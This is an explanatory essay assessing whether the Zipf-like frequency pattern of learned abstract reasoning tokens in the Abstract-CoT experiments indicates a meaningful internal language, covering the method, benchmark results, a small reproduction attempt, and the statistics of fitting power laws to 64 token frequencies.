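# Does a Zipf-like frequency pattern in learned reasoning tokens show a meaningful internal language?

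## What are learned reasoning codes and Zipf's law, and what would "meaningful" mean?

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. These models answer hard questions better when they first write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought. A learned reasoning code replaces that text with invented symbols. Developers add these symbols to the model's vocabulary without assigning them meanings, and the model learns how to use them during training.

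Zipf's law comes from the study of word counts. In a long English text, the second most common word occurs about half as often as the most common one, the third about a third as often, and so on. In April 2026, Ramji, Naseem and Fernandez Astudillo of IBM Research reported in *Thinking Without Words* that the symbols of one learned reasoning code had developed a frequency distribution resembling Zipf's law during reinforcement learning. They read the pattern as "indicating that meaningful concepts and re-use patterns are learned". However, other processes produce similar curves, including some that involve no meaning, and "meaningful" covers several claims, one of which can be true when another is false.

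### Words, vectors and invented symbols

The transformer, the network design behind most current language models, performs a fixed number of sequential steps for each token. That limits what one pass through the network can compute. A chain of thought eases the limit, as Halverson explains in *Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), because the model reads back what it has written and can take further steps from there. The price is length: many reasoning models generate thousands of tokens for a single query, according to Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026), in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*

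Latent reasoning is intermediate reasoning carried by something other than readable text, which in most work means continuous vectors. At each position the network computes a hidden state, a long list of numbers. In ordinary generation, the model turns the final hidden state into probabilities over the vocabulary and picks one token. *The Weight of Silence* (2026) describes this as a collapse of the vector into a single word. Coconut, a much-studied latent method, skips this step and feeds the final hidden state back in as the next input, so one vector could in principle hold several candidate next steps. *A Survey on Latent Reasoning* (2025) puts the capacity of a text token at about 15 bits and that of a hidden state of 2,560 sixteen-bit numbers at 40,960 bits. The second figure measures the storage the vector takes up, not the amount of reasoning it contains.

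Abstract tokens, at the other extreme, are discrete symbols added to the model's vocabulary and used only in its reasoning. The full set is called the codebook, and M is its size. Ramji and colleagues mainly used M = 64, which allows at most 6 bits per token. They named the tokens with letters, such as C and AE, but no one assigned the tokens meanings. Their example is a question about a car's outward and return journeys. A written chain of thought takes eight steps of algebra to reach the answer, 120 km, while the abstract version reaches it after thirteen tokens, beginning C, AE, F. The sequence of abstract tokens produced for one prompt is called a trace.

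*Why Struggle with Continuous Latents?* (2026) argues that continuous states give supervised training no fixed targets like those text tokens provide, and therefore proposes converting them into discrete latent tokens. Discrete tokens also make it easier to measure frequencies, because counting continuous vectors would first require deciding which ones are the same.

Hidden states also carry information from the reasoning to the answer, however. The network computes one at each abstract token's position, and later positions can use it. Two prompts could therefore produce the same abstract tokens but different hidden states. When Ramji and colleagues analyse how information from the written reasoning reaches the answer early in training, they treat the hidden states at the abstract tokens' positions as the channel.

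### How training shapes the symbols

New tokens start with random embeddings, the vectors that represent them inside the model, and are useless at first. A period of supervised training, the warm-up, gives them useful embeddings. Reinforcement learning then adjusts how the model uses them. The family of methods that matters here is policy-gradient training: sample the model's behaviour, score it, and shift the model's parameters so that better-scoring behaviour becomes more probable. Ramji and colleagues used a version called GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. For each prompt the model produces a group of attempts, and a scoring rule or a second model gives each attempt a reward. The algorithm then computes an advantage for each one:

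advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

If two of four attempts are correct, with reward 1, and two are wrong, with reward 0, the mean and standard deviation of the rewards are both 0.5. The correct attempts therefore get an advantage of +1 and the wrong ones −1. The update makes the tokens in the correct attempts more likely and those in the wrong attempts less likely. A penalty limits how far the model's probabilities move from those of a reference model, and it grows as they move further away. Ramji and colleagues used the model from the end of the warm-up as the reference.

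This scheme credits whole attempts, so every token in a successful trace gets the same advantage, even if it did not contribute to the answer. A reward for correct answers also does not favour readable intermediate text. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes an influential reasoning model built with GRPO. A first version, rewarded only for correct answers and for putting its reasoning between the right markers, sometimes mixed English and Chinese in one chain of thought. The developers later added a reward for keeping to one language, which slightly lowered performance.

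### Rank, frequency and information

To draw a rank-frequency curve, count each symbol, sort the counts from largest to smallest, and plot frequency against rank. Zipf's law holds when the curve follows

f(r) = C / r^s

where f(r) is the frequency of the symbol at rank r, C is a constant, and the exponent s is close to 1. Linders and Louwerse (2022), in *Zipf's law revisited*, credit the first report to Estoup; the linguist George Kingsley Zipf made it famous. *Who's afraid of George Kingsley Zipf?* gives a small English example. In one collection of text "the" occurs almost 70,000 times, so the law with s = 1 predicts about 35,000 for the word at rank 2. That word is "of", with just over 36,000. On logarithmic axes the formula becomes a straight line with slope −s, and a regression on the thousand most common words in the collection gives a slope of −0.98.

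Even natural-language text, which inspired Zipf's law, is only loosely "Zipf-like". Moreno-Sánchez, Font-Clos and Corral (2016), in *Large-Scale Analysis of Zipf's Law in English Texts*, tested three versions of the law on more than 30,000 texts, and the most successful version fitted more than 40% of them over the whole range of frequencies. Deviations tend to occur at the ends of the range, where the few most common words are often more frequent than predicted and the rarest ones stray from the smooth curve, as Berman and Stapleton (2026) point out in *A path to natural language through tokenisation and transformers*.

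If 64 abstract tokens followed Zipf's law exactly with s = 1, the most common would make up about 21% of all tokens used, the second most common about 10.5%, and the least common about 0.3%.

How much such a code could carry is a matter of entropy, which measures the unpredictability of a symbol. It is roughly the average number of well-chosen yes-or-no questions needed to identify the symbol, and its unit is the bit:

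H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log₂ p(z)

Here p(z) is the probability of symbol z, and the sum runs over the codebook. If 64 tokens are equally common, the entropy is 6 bits. If their frequencies follow Zipf's law exactly, the formula Berman and Stapleton derive gives about 4.9 bits. An uneven code is more predictable, so each token can carry less information on average.

Whether the tokens do carry anything about the prompt is a separate matter, and it calls for mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another:

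I(Z; X) = H(Z) − H(Z | X)

X is the prompt, and H(Z | X) is the uncertainty that remains about the token once the prompt is known. *Emergent Language* (2024), a survey of codes that artificial agents develop among themselves, gives a formula of the same form for how strongly an agent's messages are related to its situation.

How closely tokens follow Zipf's law does not determine how much information they carry about the prompt. If a model drew each abstract token at random from Zipfian frequencies, whatever the prompt, its rank-frequency curve would match the law closely, but the mutual information between token and prompt would be zero. If there were instead 64 equally common kinds of problem and the model reserved one token for each, the curve would be flat, but each token would carry the full 6 bits about the kind of problem. Sorting the token counts discards which prompt each token was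 produced for, and analyzing the curve cannot recover it.

### Four senses of "meaningful"

A code is *informative* if its use depends on the prompt, meaning that the mutual information between prompts and traces is above zero. This is a weak requirement, since a code that reflected only the length of the prompt would meet it.

It is *causal* if changing the tokens changes the answer. Symbols can be informative without being causal, as Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019) showed in *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*. They used reinforcement learning to train pairs of agents on simple games in which each agent chose an action and could also send messages to its partner. In one scenario, the messages carried information about what the sender would do next but had no effect on the partner. The correlation was a by-product of the task and the way the agents' networks were built.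 Lowe and colleagues therefore distinguish "positive signaling", where messages carry information, from "positive listening", where they affect the receiver. They propose measuring the latter by swapping the message and seeing whether the receiver's behaviour changes.

In a reasoning model, the sender and receiver are the same network at an earlier and a later position, but the later position can still fail to use what the earlier one produced. Dilgren and Wiegreffe cut latent reasoning short in two kinds of model that reason in continuous vectors. On two sets of logic problems, the models almost always gave the same answer with no latent steps as with all six. On arithmetic problems, they needed at least some of the steps. In *How Do Latent Reasoning Methods Perform Under Weak and Strong Supervision?*, Cui, Dai and colleagues (2026) also observed latent reasoning methods reaching high accuracy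 through shortcuts that bypassed the latent steps. Abstract tokens may behave differently from vectors, but these results mean we can't assume that a reasoning trace affects the answer.

Tokens can also have a causal effect on the answer without carrying any information about the prompt. For example, a model might produce the same string of tokens for every prompt and answer badly whenever someone altered the string.

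A code is *compositional* if the meaning of a whole depends systematically on its parts and their arrangement. "Red circle" and "blue circle" share a word because they share a shape, and a person who also knows "red square" can work out "blue square". A code that gave each of the four an unrelated symbol would be just as informative, and a listener who had memorised the list would respond just as well. *Semantics and Spatiality of Emergent Communication* (2024) notes, in reviewing earlier work, that codes neural networks develop on their own are often of this less orderly kind. Success at a task does not show that a code is compositional, even when the task includes unfamiliar cases. *Compositionality and Generalization in Emergent Languages* (2020) reports agents that communicated about new combinations of attributes in codes that were not compositional by any of the measures applied. One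 code reached over 99% accuracy on new combinations with a compositionality score of 0.70 out of 1. No highly compositional code in the same experiments had low accuracy, so compositionality does seem to help where it appears.

Finally, a code is *decodable* if an outside observer can recover its content and check the result. This depends on the observer's methods as well as on the code. For this reason, *What Makes a Latent Thought Valid?* (Seddik and Fard, 2026) leaves interpretability, which it calls "a property of an observer", out of its definition of a valid latent thought. A code may be opaque to a human reader even though the right tool can decode it. It may also be informative, causal and regular before anyone has worked out how to read it, just as an undeciphered script may record a language with an ordinary grammar.

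The four properties are related, but none entails all the others. A code must be informative if an observer can recover facts about the prompt from the traces alone, or if its parts stand systematically for features of the prompt. A decodable code can still be a list of labels without compositional structure, and a model can compute its answer without using its code, even if that code is informative, compositional and decodable.

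## What did the Abstract-CoT experiment find?

Ramji and colleagues applied Abstract Chain-of-Thought (Abstract-CoT) to models that could already follow instructions. On a mathematics benchmark, their best version came close to the accuracy of written reasoning with less than a tenth of the output. When they counted how often the model used each learned reasoning token, the frequencies formed a Zipf-like curve, even though the training did not reward any particular frequency pattern.

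### Training a model to use empty symbols

While the model is producing a trace, the software lets it pick only abstract tokens or the marker that ends the trace. It does this by rescaling the model's probabilities:

p′(a) = p(a) / Σ p(u)

Here p(a) is the model's ordinary probability for token a, and the sum runs over the permitted tokens. Suppose the model gives TOKEN_F a probability of 0.002 and all the permitted tokens together 0.004. The software then picks TOKEN_F half the time, even though the model would almost never produce it without this constraint. After 128 abstract tokens, the software forces the end marker, and the model writes its answer in ordinary text. Even an untrained model would produce traces under this constraint, but training has to make them useful.

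Ideally, training would maximise the probability of the right answer summed over every possible trace. With 64 tokens and 128 positions, there are about 10²³¹ full-length traces, too many to sum over. Ramji and colleagues instead alternate between generating traces and training the model on them. The warm-up has three rounds of this and uses 600,000 examples, each with a prompt, a written chain of thought and a reference answer.

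Each round has two phases. In the first, the model trains on a sequence containing the prompt, the written reasoning, the abstract trace and the answer, in that order. Transformers use attention to draw information from earlier positions, and a mask can block some of those positions. Here, the abstract positions can use information from the prompt and the written reasoning, while the answer can use information from the prompt and the abstract positions but not directly from the written reasoning. Information from the written reasoning can therefore reach the answer only through the abstract positions.

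In the first round, the tokens in those positions are random. For each step of the written reasoning, the procedure inserts a random number of abstract tokens, up to half the length of the step, and draws every one with equal probability from the codebook. Apart from the length of the trace, then, the choice of tokens says nothing about the reasoning, and the hidden states have to carry it. The paper's own bound makes the same point:

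I(C; Y | X, Z) ≤ I(C; S | X, Z)

X is the prompt, C the written reasoning, Z the trace, S the hidden states at the abstract positions, and Y the answer. Both sides of the bound treat the trace as known, so the bound concerns the information the hidden states carry beyond the tokens' identities, which a frequency count cannot measure. From the second round on, the model generates the traces for this phase itself, after reading the prompt and the written reasoning.

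The second phase, self-distillation, removes the written reasoning. The model generates a trace from the prompt alone and is then trained to produce that trace followed by the reference answer. This matches actual use, where the model has no written reasoning to draw on.

The model never has to reconstruct the written reasoning from the tokens. Ramji and colleagues deliberately leave it free to find other routes to the answer, so any link between a token and a concept would have to arise as a side effect of answering well. By contrast, *Why Struggle with Continuous Latents?* derives discrete tokens from a rendered version of the written reasoning so that the meaning can be recovered.

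The next stage is reinforcement learning with GRPO for one million episodes. The model generates a trace and an answer, and gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, scores the result from 0 to 10, with instructions to consider helpfulness, accuracy, clarity, relevance and safety. The resulting advantage applies to both the trace and the answer, so this stage can raise scores by improving the traces, the prose of the answers, or both. Ramji and colleagues mention the option of updating only the abstract tokens, which would have helped separate the two effects, but they report no results for it.

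### Benchmark results

The main tests cover mathematics problems (MATH-500), general instructions (AlpacaEval, scored by how often a judge prefers the model's response over a reference response) and questions that require combining several facts (HotpotQA, scored by overlap with the correct answer). The table gives the scores for Qwen3-8B, an eight-billion-parameter model from Alibaba, with the average number of generated tokens in brackets.

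| Training | MATH-500 | HotpotQA | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 82.4 (1,205) | 51.1 (527) | 52.4 (322) |
| Pause tokens | 78.6 (142) | 49.0 (173) | 46.7 (212) |
| Stepwise internalization | 88.6 (169) | 52.7 (136) | 55.3 (245) |
| Supervised, answers only | 85.8 (394) | 51.3 (331) | 54.9 (298) |
| Supervised, written reasoning | 89.8 (1,522) | 54.8 (679) | 57.0 (460) |
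| Supervised, written reasoning, then RL | 92.6 (1,671) | 58.1 (735) | 58.4 (496) |
| Abstract-CoT, RL only | 82.0 (118) | 49.0 (149) | 50.4 (229) |
| Abstract-CoT, warm-up only | 88.0 (173) | 53.7 (174) | 55.9 (251) |
| Abstract-CoT, warm-up and RL | 90.8 (144) | 58.8 (171) | 60.8 (225) |

After both stages of training, Abstract-CoT scored 1.8 points below the best written-reasoning model on MATH-500 and slightly above it on the other two tests. Scores were similarly close across model sizes. On MATH-500, Qwen3-32B scored 94.6 using 167 tokens with Abstract-CoT and 95.0 using 1,832 tokens with written reasoning. IBM's three-billion-parameter Granite 4.0 Micro scored 74.4 with Abstract-CoT and 73.8 with written reasoning. The tables give no margins of error, so differences of a point or less deserve little weight.

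The headline result is "up to 11.6× fewer reasoning tokens". That figure is 1,671 divided by 144, and both totals include the answer as well as the reasoning, so it is the reduction in the length of the whole output.

Some of the reasoning may also have moved into the answer. On AIME'25, a set of hard competition problems, Abstract-CoT scored 24.4% with an average of 3,438 tokens per problem, while written reasoning scored 25.6% with 9,343. At most 128 of those 3,438 tokens can belong to the abstract trace. The other 3,300 or so are ordinary text, which is long enough to include written reasoning. The examples for easier problems vary in how much working the answer shows. In one, the model correctly answers that 1,116 five-digit numbers are divisible by 5 and have digits summing to 20, with no visible working after the trace. In another, about the area of a triangle, its answer names Heron's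 formula and the semi-perimeter.

A baseline called stepwise internalization makes it harder to credit the abstract tokens for Abstract-CoT's results. It trains a model on written reasoning and gradually removes the steps until the model answers without them, using no abstract tokens. On MATH-500 with Qwen3-8B it scored 88.6, slightly higher than Abstract-CoT after warm-up alone. Abstract-CoT did better on the other two tests, and on all three with the smaller models, so the abstract warm-up seems to have some advantage. But Ramji and colleagues did not give stepwise internalization the reinforcement learning that Abstract-CoT received, so their final comparison doesn't separate the effect of the tokens from the effect of the extra training.

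The codebook experiments are better evidence that the symbols matter. Ramji and colleagues trained versions with 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512 abstract tokens. With one token, traces can differ only in length. On HotpotQA, scores after warm-up rose almost steadily from one token to 64 and then fell. On AlpacaEval they peaked at 64, and on MATH-500 they levelled off at the larger sizes. If the model needed only extra positions for computation, one repeated symbol should have done about as well as 64. However, a larger codebook also adds trainable embeddings and makes the positions easier to tell apart, which could help even if no token stood for anything.

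### How often the model used each token

The random traces at the start of the warm-up gave every token the same expected frequency, about 1.6% with a codebook of 64. By the end of the warm-up, the model used a few tokens often and some others barely at all. Reinforcement learning then made TOKEN_F far more common than any other token, and also made some of the rare tokens more common. Ramji and colleagues describe the final frequencies, sorted by rank, as a power law "akin to Zipf's law". They base this on the look of the plot, though judging how well a power law fits 64 frequencies requires a statistical test.

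Ramji and colleagues also tried drawing the initial random traces from a power-law distribution, and cycling through the tokens in alphabetical order. Both worked less well than uniform draws, though the paper doesn't report by how much or why. One plausible reason the power law did worse is that a token's embedding improves only when the token appears in training. Under an exact Zipf distribution with exponent 1, the rarest of 64 tokens would appear about a fifth as often as under a uniform one. Because the main experiment started from uniform draws, its final curve is not left over from a skewed starting point. The comparison also shows that giving meaningless tokens Zipf-like frequencies does not make them more useful.

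Ramji and colleagues plotted token frequencies for codebook sizes from 2 to 512 and found that larger codebooks showed a clearer power-law shape and left more tokens relatively unused. The limit of 128 tokens per trace cannot by itself explain the unused tokens, since the model could use different parts of the codebook for different prompts.

Performance was best at M = 64 and then levelled off or declined, even though token frequencies in the larger codebooks more clearly resembled a power law. If a Zipf-like curve were a sign of a better-developed language, one would expect performance to keep improving as the resemblance grew, or at least some explanation of why it didn't.

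The comparison with "cold-start" training seems to support Ramji and colleagues' view better. They skipped the warm-up and applied reinforcement learning to tokens with random embeddings, again with M = 64. The model used the tokens uniformly at first, but soon used TOKEN_T most, which was not the most common token after the warm-up. Several other tokens became almost as common, and many hardly appeared. Ramji and colleagues judge this distribution less like a power law, and the model also performed worse, scoring 82.0 on MATH-500 against 90.8 with the warm-up. But the warm-up could have caused both differences independently, by giving the tokens usable embeddings and by setting the frequencies from which reinforcement learning started. Ramji and colleagues suggest that much longer cold-start training might have a similar effect to the warm-up.

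The most frequent token changed from TOKEN_F to TOKEN_T, which is unsurprising because the names are arbitrary. The change shows that no particular token always ranks first. A reader who learned what TOKEN_F did in one model could not apply that knowledge to another.

### From frequencies to concepts

Ramji and colleagues claim that the curve reflects meaningful concepts, and they list this among the paper's contributions. For the larger codebooks, they suggest that the model reuses some tokens for common concepts and reserves others for rare ones. They take TOKEN_F's top rank as a sign that the model uses it in many different settings.

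Other parts of the paper are more cautious. The discussion section calls compositionality a hypothesis and leaves the study of how the model learns concepts to future work, although an earlier passage treats a drop in scores after shuffling the tokens as compelling evidence of compositional behaviour. The version for a workshop at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, is more cautious still. In its abstract, *Learning Efficient Latent Reasoning with Abstract Chain-of-Thought* (Ramji, Naseem and Astudillo) reports "emergent non-uniform usage over the codebook" and compares it to power-law dynamics in pre-training, the stage in which a model first learns from large amounts of text. The abstract mentions a new "reasoning language" but doesn't claim that the frequencies reveal concepts.

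Token counts are enough to support the workshop claim. The stronger claim also requires that the model tends to use a particular token when a particular concept comes up. Testing this would require sorting each token's occurrences by the kind of prompt or the step of the reasoning, and the paper reports no such breakdown. The frequency plots look the same whether TOKEN_F is the counterpart of "the", a common word with a definite grammatical job, or a habit that training never had a reason to remove. They also look the same whether a rarely used token stands for a rare concept or is one that the model never learned to use.

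The paper's examples are only weak evidence that traces depend on the prompt. The trace for the five-digit-number problem begins R, C, M, BA, Q, and the trace for a request to explain public-key cryptography begins T, C, F, L, AD. However, the model samples each token from a probability distribution, so two traces would usually differ even if the prompt had no influence. A proper test would generate many traces for each prompt and check whether they resemble one another more than they resemble traces for other prompts.

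In a later post about the work, Ramji, Naseem and Fernandez Astudillo argue for the method mainly on its efficiency and stress that it depends on the warm-up. They acknowledge that they cannot yet monitor the traces in a way people can understand, and they do not discuss the frequency pattern again.

### An attempt to reproduce the method

At least one other paper, *Latent Thought Flow* (2026), cites the workshop version of the work. The experiment is hard to reproduce because the April paper doesn't link to any code and the original training used up to 32 high-end H100 processors.

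One small-scale attempt, run on a single H100, is public on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. *Qwen2.5-Math-7B Abstract-CoT minimal warmup checkpoint*, by LauraGG, describes the first stage, a single warm-up round on 3,000 examples. By then the traces had already shrunk to about nine tokens, the minimum length. Reinforcement learning did not fix this. According to the description of the final model, *Qwen2.5-Math-7B Abstract-CoT (compressed reasoning via GRPO)*, the model produced nearly the same nine tokens whatever the prompt.

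LauraGG then tested whether those tokens affected the answers, using 100 MATH-500 problems and a majority vote over eight attempts at each. The model scored 51% with its own trace, 54% with random abstract tokens in its place and 52% with no trace. The three-point gap is too small to suggest that random tokens are better, but there is no sign that the model's own tokens helped. The reasoning took place in the answer, in ordinary text that training had made more concise.

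This is weak evidence against the original result. LauraGG estimates that the attempt used about 0.5% of the original computing power for the warm-up and 5% for reinforcement learning, and Ramji and colleagues had reported that the method fails without an adequate warm-up. The attempt also rewarded correct answers directly and penalised length, instead of using scores from another model. In the original experiment, shuffling or truncating the traces lowered the scores, so those traces probably affected the answers. The description of the attempt includes no token frequencies, so it doesn't test the Zipf-like curve.

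The attempt is more useful as a warning that benchmark scores can be misread. The untrained model's written reasoning, cut off at 240 tokens, scored only 19%. A score of 51% at a similar length could easily have been credited to the abstract tokens if LauraGG had not tested replacing and removing them. Ramji and colleagues do not report either test for their own models.

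## Can 64 frequencies establish a power law?

Ramji and colleagues judged by eye that their token frequencies followed a power law. Moreno-Sánchez and colleagues note that researchers have usually checked Zipf's law this way, by plotting the logarithm of frequency against the logarithm of rank and looking for a roughly straight stretch with a slope near −1. That stretch can be long in a text with thousands of different words, but it has to be short with only 64 abstract tokens. Over a short range, several unrelated curves look much like Zipf's law.

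The text of the April paper gives no fitted exponent, goodness-of-fit test, or comparison of the power law with other curves. It also doesn't show how much the frequencies vary between training runs that differ only in their random seed, the number that determines random choices such as the starting embeddings. Measuring that variation would take a lot of compute because the training must be repeated, but the other analyses need only the token counts.

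### What sorting does by itself

A rank-frequency curve can never rise, because sorting puts the most common token first. Any inequality between tokens therefore becomes a downward slope, whatever caused it. Sorting also limits how high the curve can go. The r most common tokens each have a share of at least f(r), and together their shares cannot exceed 1, so

f(r) ≤ 1/r

This upper limit has the shape of Zipf's law with an exponent of 1. On logarithmic axes, it is a straight line with slope −1, and every possible rank-frequency curve lies on or below it. The exact Zipf curve for 64 tokens is parallel to this line, with frequencies about a fifth as large.

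Even tokens with equal probabilities produce a falling curve in a finite sample. Piantadosi (2014), in *Zipf's word frequency law in natural language*, points out that some of them will occur more often than others by chance, and ranking them by count turns those differences into a downward slope. Suppose a model picks 640 tokens from a codebook of 64, all equally likely. Each should appear ten times on average, but the most common will typically appear about 18 times and the least common three or four. With 64,000 tokens the effect nearly disappears, and the most common token appears only about 7% more often than average.

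This kind of luck probably doesn't explain why TOKEN_F pulled so far ahead in the Abstract-CoT experiment. But it could still distort the rare end of the plot, and the text doesn't state how many tokens were counted. In *Bias in Zipf's Law Estimators*, Pilgrim and Hills (2020) show the distortion in a case of similar size, with 200 samples drawn from 60 events whose probabilities followed Zipf's law exactly. The sorted counts still differed clearly from the true curve, because sparsely sampled events tend to bunch up above it and then drop sharply at the end.

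### How little room 64 ranks leave

Ranks 1 to 64 span 1.8 powers of ten. On a logarithmic axis, the eight most common tokens take up half the width, because 64 is 8 × 8, while the 32 rarest, half the codebook, share the last sixth. The candidate curves differ most in that last sixth.

Smaller codebooks provide even fewer frequencies to test. With two tokens, any split fits a power law exactly. If one token has 70% of the uses and the other 30%, for example, the exponent is log₂(70/30), or about 1.2. Ramji and colleagues found the power-law shape more evident in larger codebooks, which may be partly because smaller ones have too few frequencies to show much of a shape.

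Individual books are not a good model for these ranks either. Zanette (2012), in *Statistical Patterns in Written Language*, plots the word counts of the *Aeneid*, *Don Quijote* and *David Copperfield*. In these curves, frequency falls slowly at first, forming a "shoulder", and follows a power law only after several tens of ranks. In *David Copperfield*, "the" occurs 13,763 times and "I" 13,472 times, whereas Zipf's law predicts that the most common word occurs twice as often as the second. Zanette fits his straight lines between ranks 50 and 1,000, a range that includes only the last 15 ranks of a 64-token codebook.

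### Three curves for a codebook of 64

A worked example shows how close the alternatives come. The first set of frequencies follows Zipf's law exactly, with an exponent of 1.

The second comes from a stick broken at 63 random points. Each of the 64 pieces stands for a token, and its length is the token's share of all uses. The expected length of the piece at rank r is

f(r) = (1/64) × (1/r + 1/(r+1) + … + 1/64)

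For the third, each token receives a random score from a Gaussian distribution (the bell curve) with a standard deviation of 1.5. A softmax, the function language models use to turn scores into probabilities, then gives

f(i) = exp(score of i) / Σ exp(score of j)

A token one standard deviation above the mean is about 4.5 times as probable as one at the mean. The exponential of a Gaussian variable has a lognormal distribution, so this column also shows lognormal frequencies.

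| | Exact Zipf | Broken stick | Softmax of Gaussian scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share at rank 1 | 0.211 | 0.074 | about 0.17 |
| Share at rank 2 | 0.105 | 0.058 | about 0.10 |
| Share at rank 8 | 0.026 | 0.034 | about 0.03 |
| Share at rank 32 | 0.0066 | 0.0112 | about 0.006 |
| Share at rank 64 | 0.0033 | 0.0002 | about 0.0002 |
| 8 most common tokens together | 0.57 | 0.38 | about 0.6 |
| 32 rarest tokens together | 0.14 | 0.16 | about 0.07 |
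| Best-fitting exponent | 1.00 | 0.70 | about 1.05 |

The last column gives typical values. The top share in particular varies a good deal between sets of random scores, and the middle half of its values lie between about 0.13 and 0.23.

The broken-stick curve is visibly too flat among the most common tokens, but the softmax curve is much harder to distinguish from Zipf's law. In a typical case, it stays within about 25% of the Zipf value at every rank down to 32. The large gap appears only in the tail, where the rarest token has less than a tenth of the share that Zipf's law predicts. On logarithmic axes, the softmax curve's slope is roughly −0.8 between ranks 1 and 8, a little steeper than −1 between ranks 8 and 32, and about −5 between ranks 32 and 64. A reader who expects some irregularity among rare tokens could easily mistake the whole curve for a power law with a tail that falls off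 too fast.

The exponents in the bottom row come from fitting a power law to each column by maximum likelihood. An exponent close to 1 would not distinguish Zipf's law from random scores. Even the broken stick's 0.70 falls within the range of Zanette's straight-line fits to real texts, which runs from 0.67 for the *Aeneid* to 1.20. The curve becomes steeper as the standard deviation of the scores, set here to 1.5, increases. This comparison doesn't show whether training gives tokens scores of this kind, but nothing in the scores refers to a concept or a prompt.

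### Fitting a curve and testing it

The standard treatment of the statistics is by Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2007), in *Power-law distributions in empirical data*. They warn against the usual shortcut of drawing a straight line through a log-log plot by least squares. In one test they generated 10,000 whole numbers from a power law with an exponent of 2.5. A line through the logarithm of the histogram gave 1.5, and its error estimate gave no hint that anything was wrong. Maximum likelihood, which picks the exponent under which the observed data would have been most probable, gave 2.49. (A line through the cumulative version of the data, which is closer to a rank plot, did better, at 2.57.)

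For a codebook of 64, the quantity to maximise is

ln L(s) = −s Σ n(r) ln r − N ln Σ r^(−s)

where n(r) is the count of the token at rank r, N is the total number of tokens, and both sums run over ranks 1 to 64. The best exponent is the one for which the average logarithm of rank under the power law equals the average in the data. The upper limit of 64 matters, because the common version of the formula assumes unlimited ranks and breaks down for exponents of 1 or less. Here a codebook has an advantage over a language. Pilgrim and Hills report that a finite limit improves the estimate when the number of possible symbols is known, and nobody knows the full vocabulary of a writer.

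This formula treats the tokens' observed frequency ranking as their true ranking, which makes the exponent come out too high in small samples. For six symbols with counts of 10, 3, 3, 2, 1 and 1, Pilgrim and Hills get 1.27 this way, but 1.16 when they allow for every ranking the true probabilities might have. With 64 tokens there are about 10⁸⁹ possible rankings, so they estimate the exponent by simulation instead. They generate data from many exponents, sort each set by frequency, and keep the exponents whose sorted counts resemble the real ones. If the Abstract-CoT counts are in the tens of thousands, the bias should be small.

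The estimated exponent also depends on what is fitted. According to *Statistical laws in linguistics* (2015), fitting frequency against rank gives most weight to common words, while fitting the distribution of word counts gives more weight to rare ones. *Statistical Laws in Complex Systems* (2024) compares the two methods on books and gets larger exponents from the second. So reporting an exponent near 1 would mean little without saying how it was fitted.

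Fitting a power law returns a best exponent for any data, so the exponent alone doesn't show that the fit is good. To test the fit, Clauset and colleagues measure the largest gap between the cumulative distribution of the data and that of the fitted curve. They then generate many artificial data sets from the curve, refit each one, and count how often the gap is larger than in the real data. If this happens in no more than 10% of cases, they reject the power law.

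The test is weak on small samples. Clauset and colleagues applied it to data from a power law, a lognormal and an exponential distribution. With 100 data points or fewer, it generally did not reject a power law for any of them, and all three looked roughly straight on a log-log plot.

When Clauset and colleagues analysed *Moby-Dick*, each data point was the count of one distinct word, which gave them 18,855 data points. Word frequency was the only one of their 24 data sets in which they found the power law "truly convincing", and even there it covered only the roughly 3,000 words that occur at least seven times. Counted the same way, the Abstract-CoT codebook supplies 64 data points for fitting a power law, however many traces the model produces. With 64 data points and a Zipf exponent of 1, their formula gives a standard error of about 0.12. A model trained again under the same conditions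 could plausibly have an exponent anywhere from 0.75 to 1.25.

More traces can help show whether Zipf's law accurately describes the frequencies of this one trained model. In a sample of 60,000 tokens, the rarest of the 64 should appear about 200 times under exact Zipf but only about ten times under the softmax curve, a difference that is easy to detect. More traces cannot reveal which kind of process produced the 64 frequencies, because the model still provides only one set of them.

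Comparing curves directly is more informative than testing the power law alone. The likelihood-ratio test computes

R = Σ [ln p₁(x) − ln p₂(x)]

where x runs over the data points and p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities they have under the two fitted curves. A positive R favours the first curve, provided it is large compared with its expected random variation. The obvious rivals are the lognormal, which corresponds to the softmax column, and the exponential, which corresponds to the broken stick (the pieces behave like exponential random variables divided by their sum). The test may well come out undecided. Clauset and colleagues could rule out the lognormal for just one of their 24 data sets, and they found it extremely hard to distinguish from a power law in general.

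### Tokens from the same trace

All of these formulas treat the data as independent draws, but the tokens in a trace share a prompt, and each depends on those before it. *Testing statistical laws in complex systems* (Gerlach and Altmann, 2019) shows that correlations of this sort lead standard likelihood methods to reject true laws, because the correlations make a sample look more precise than it is.

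A rough calculation gives the scale of the problem. If each trace has m tokens, and ρ is the correlation between two positions in the same trace as to whether they hold TOKEN_F, the variance of TOKEN_F's estimated share grows by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)ρ

If 1,000 traces have 60 tokens each and the correlation between tokens within each trace is 0.1, the effective sample size shrinks by a factor of 6.9, from 60,000 tokens to about 8,700 independent ones. The true correlation could be higher or lower, and anyone with the traces could measure it.

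Resampling whole traces fixes this problem. An analyst can draw 1,000 traces at random from the original 1,000, allowing repeats, then recount the tokens and refit the curve. After many repetitions, the spread of the exponents shows how uncertain the estimate is. If the model produced several traces for each prompt, the analyst should resample prompts with all their traces, because traces from the same prompt will resemble one another.

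Keeping traces whole also matters for Piantadosi's solution to the sorting problem, which is to rank words in one sample and measure their frequencies in another. If a token ranked high by chance, its frequency will drop in the second sample, and equally probable tokens will give a flat line. He randomly splits each word's occurrences between the two samples. For abstract tokens, this would solve only part of the problem, because if one odd trace repeats a token 40 times, about 20 repeats land in each sample and raise the token's frequency in both. Assigning each whole trace to one sample avoids this.

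### What the Abstract-CoT counts would allow

The analysis needs a table with one row per trace and 64 columns of counts. Half the traces would set the ranks and the other half the frequencies. The analysis would then fit a power law, a lognormal and an exponential by maximum likelihood, and resample whole traces to estimate margins of error. The comparison should also include a power law with an exponential cut-off, which bends downwards at high ranks, because *Statistical Laws in Complex Systems* suggests that it describes small collections of text better than the other generalised forms of Zipf's law considered there.

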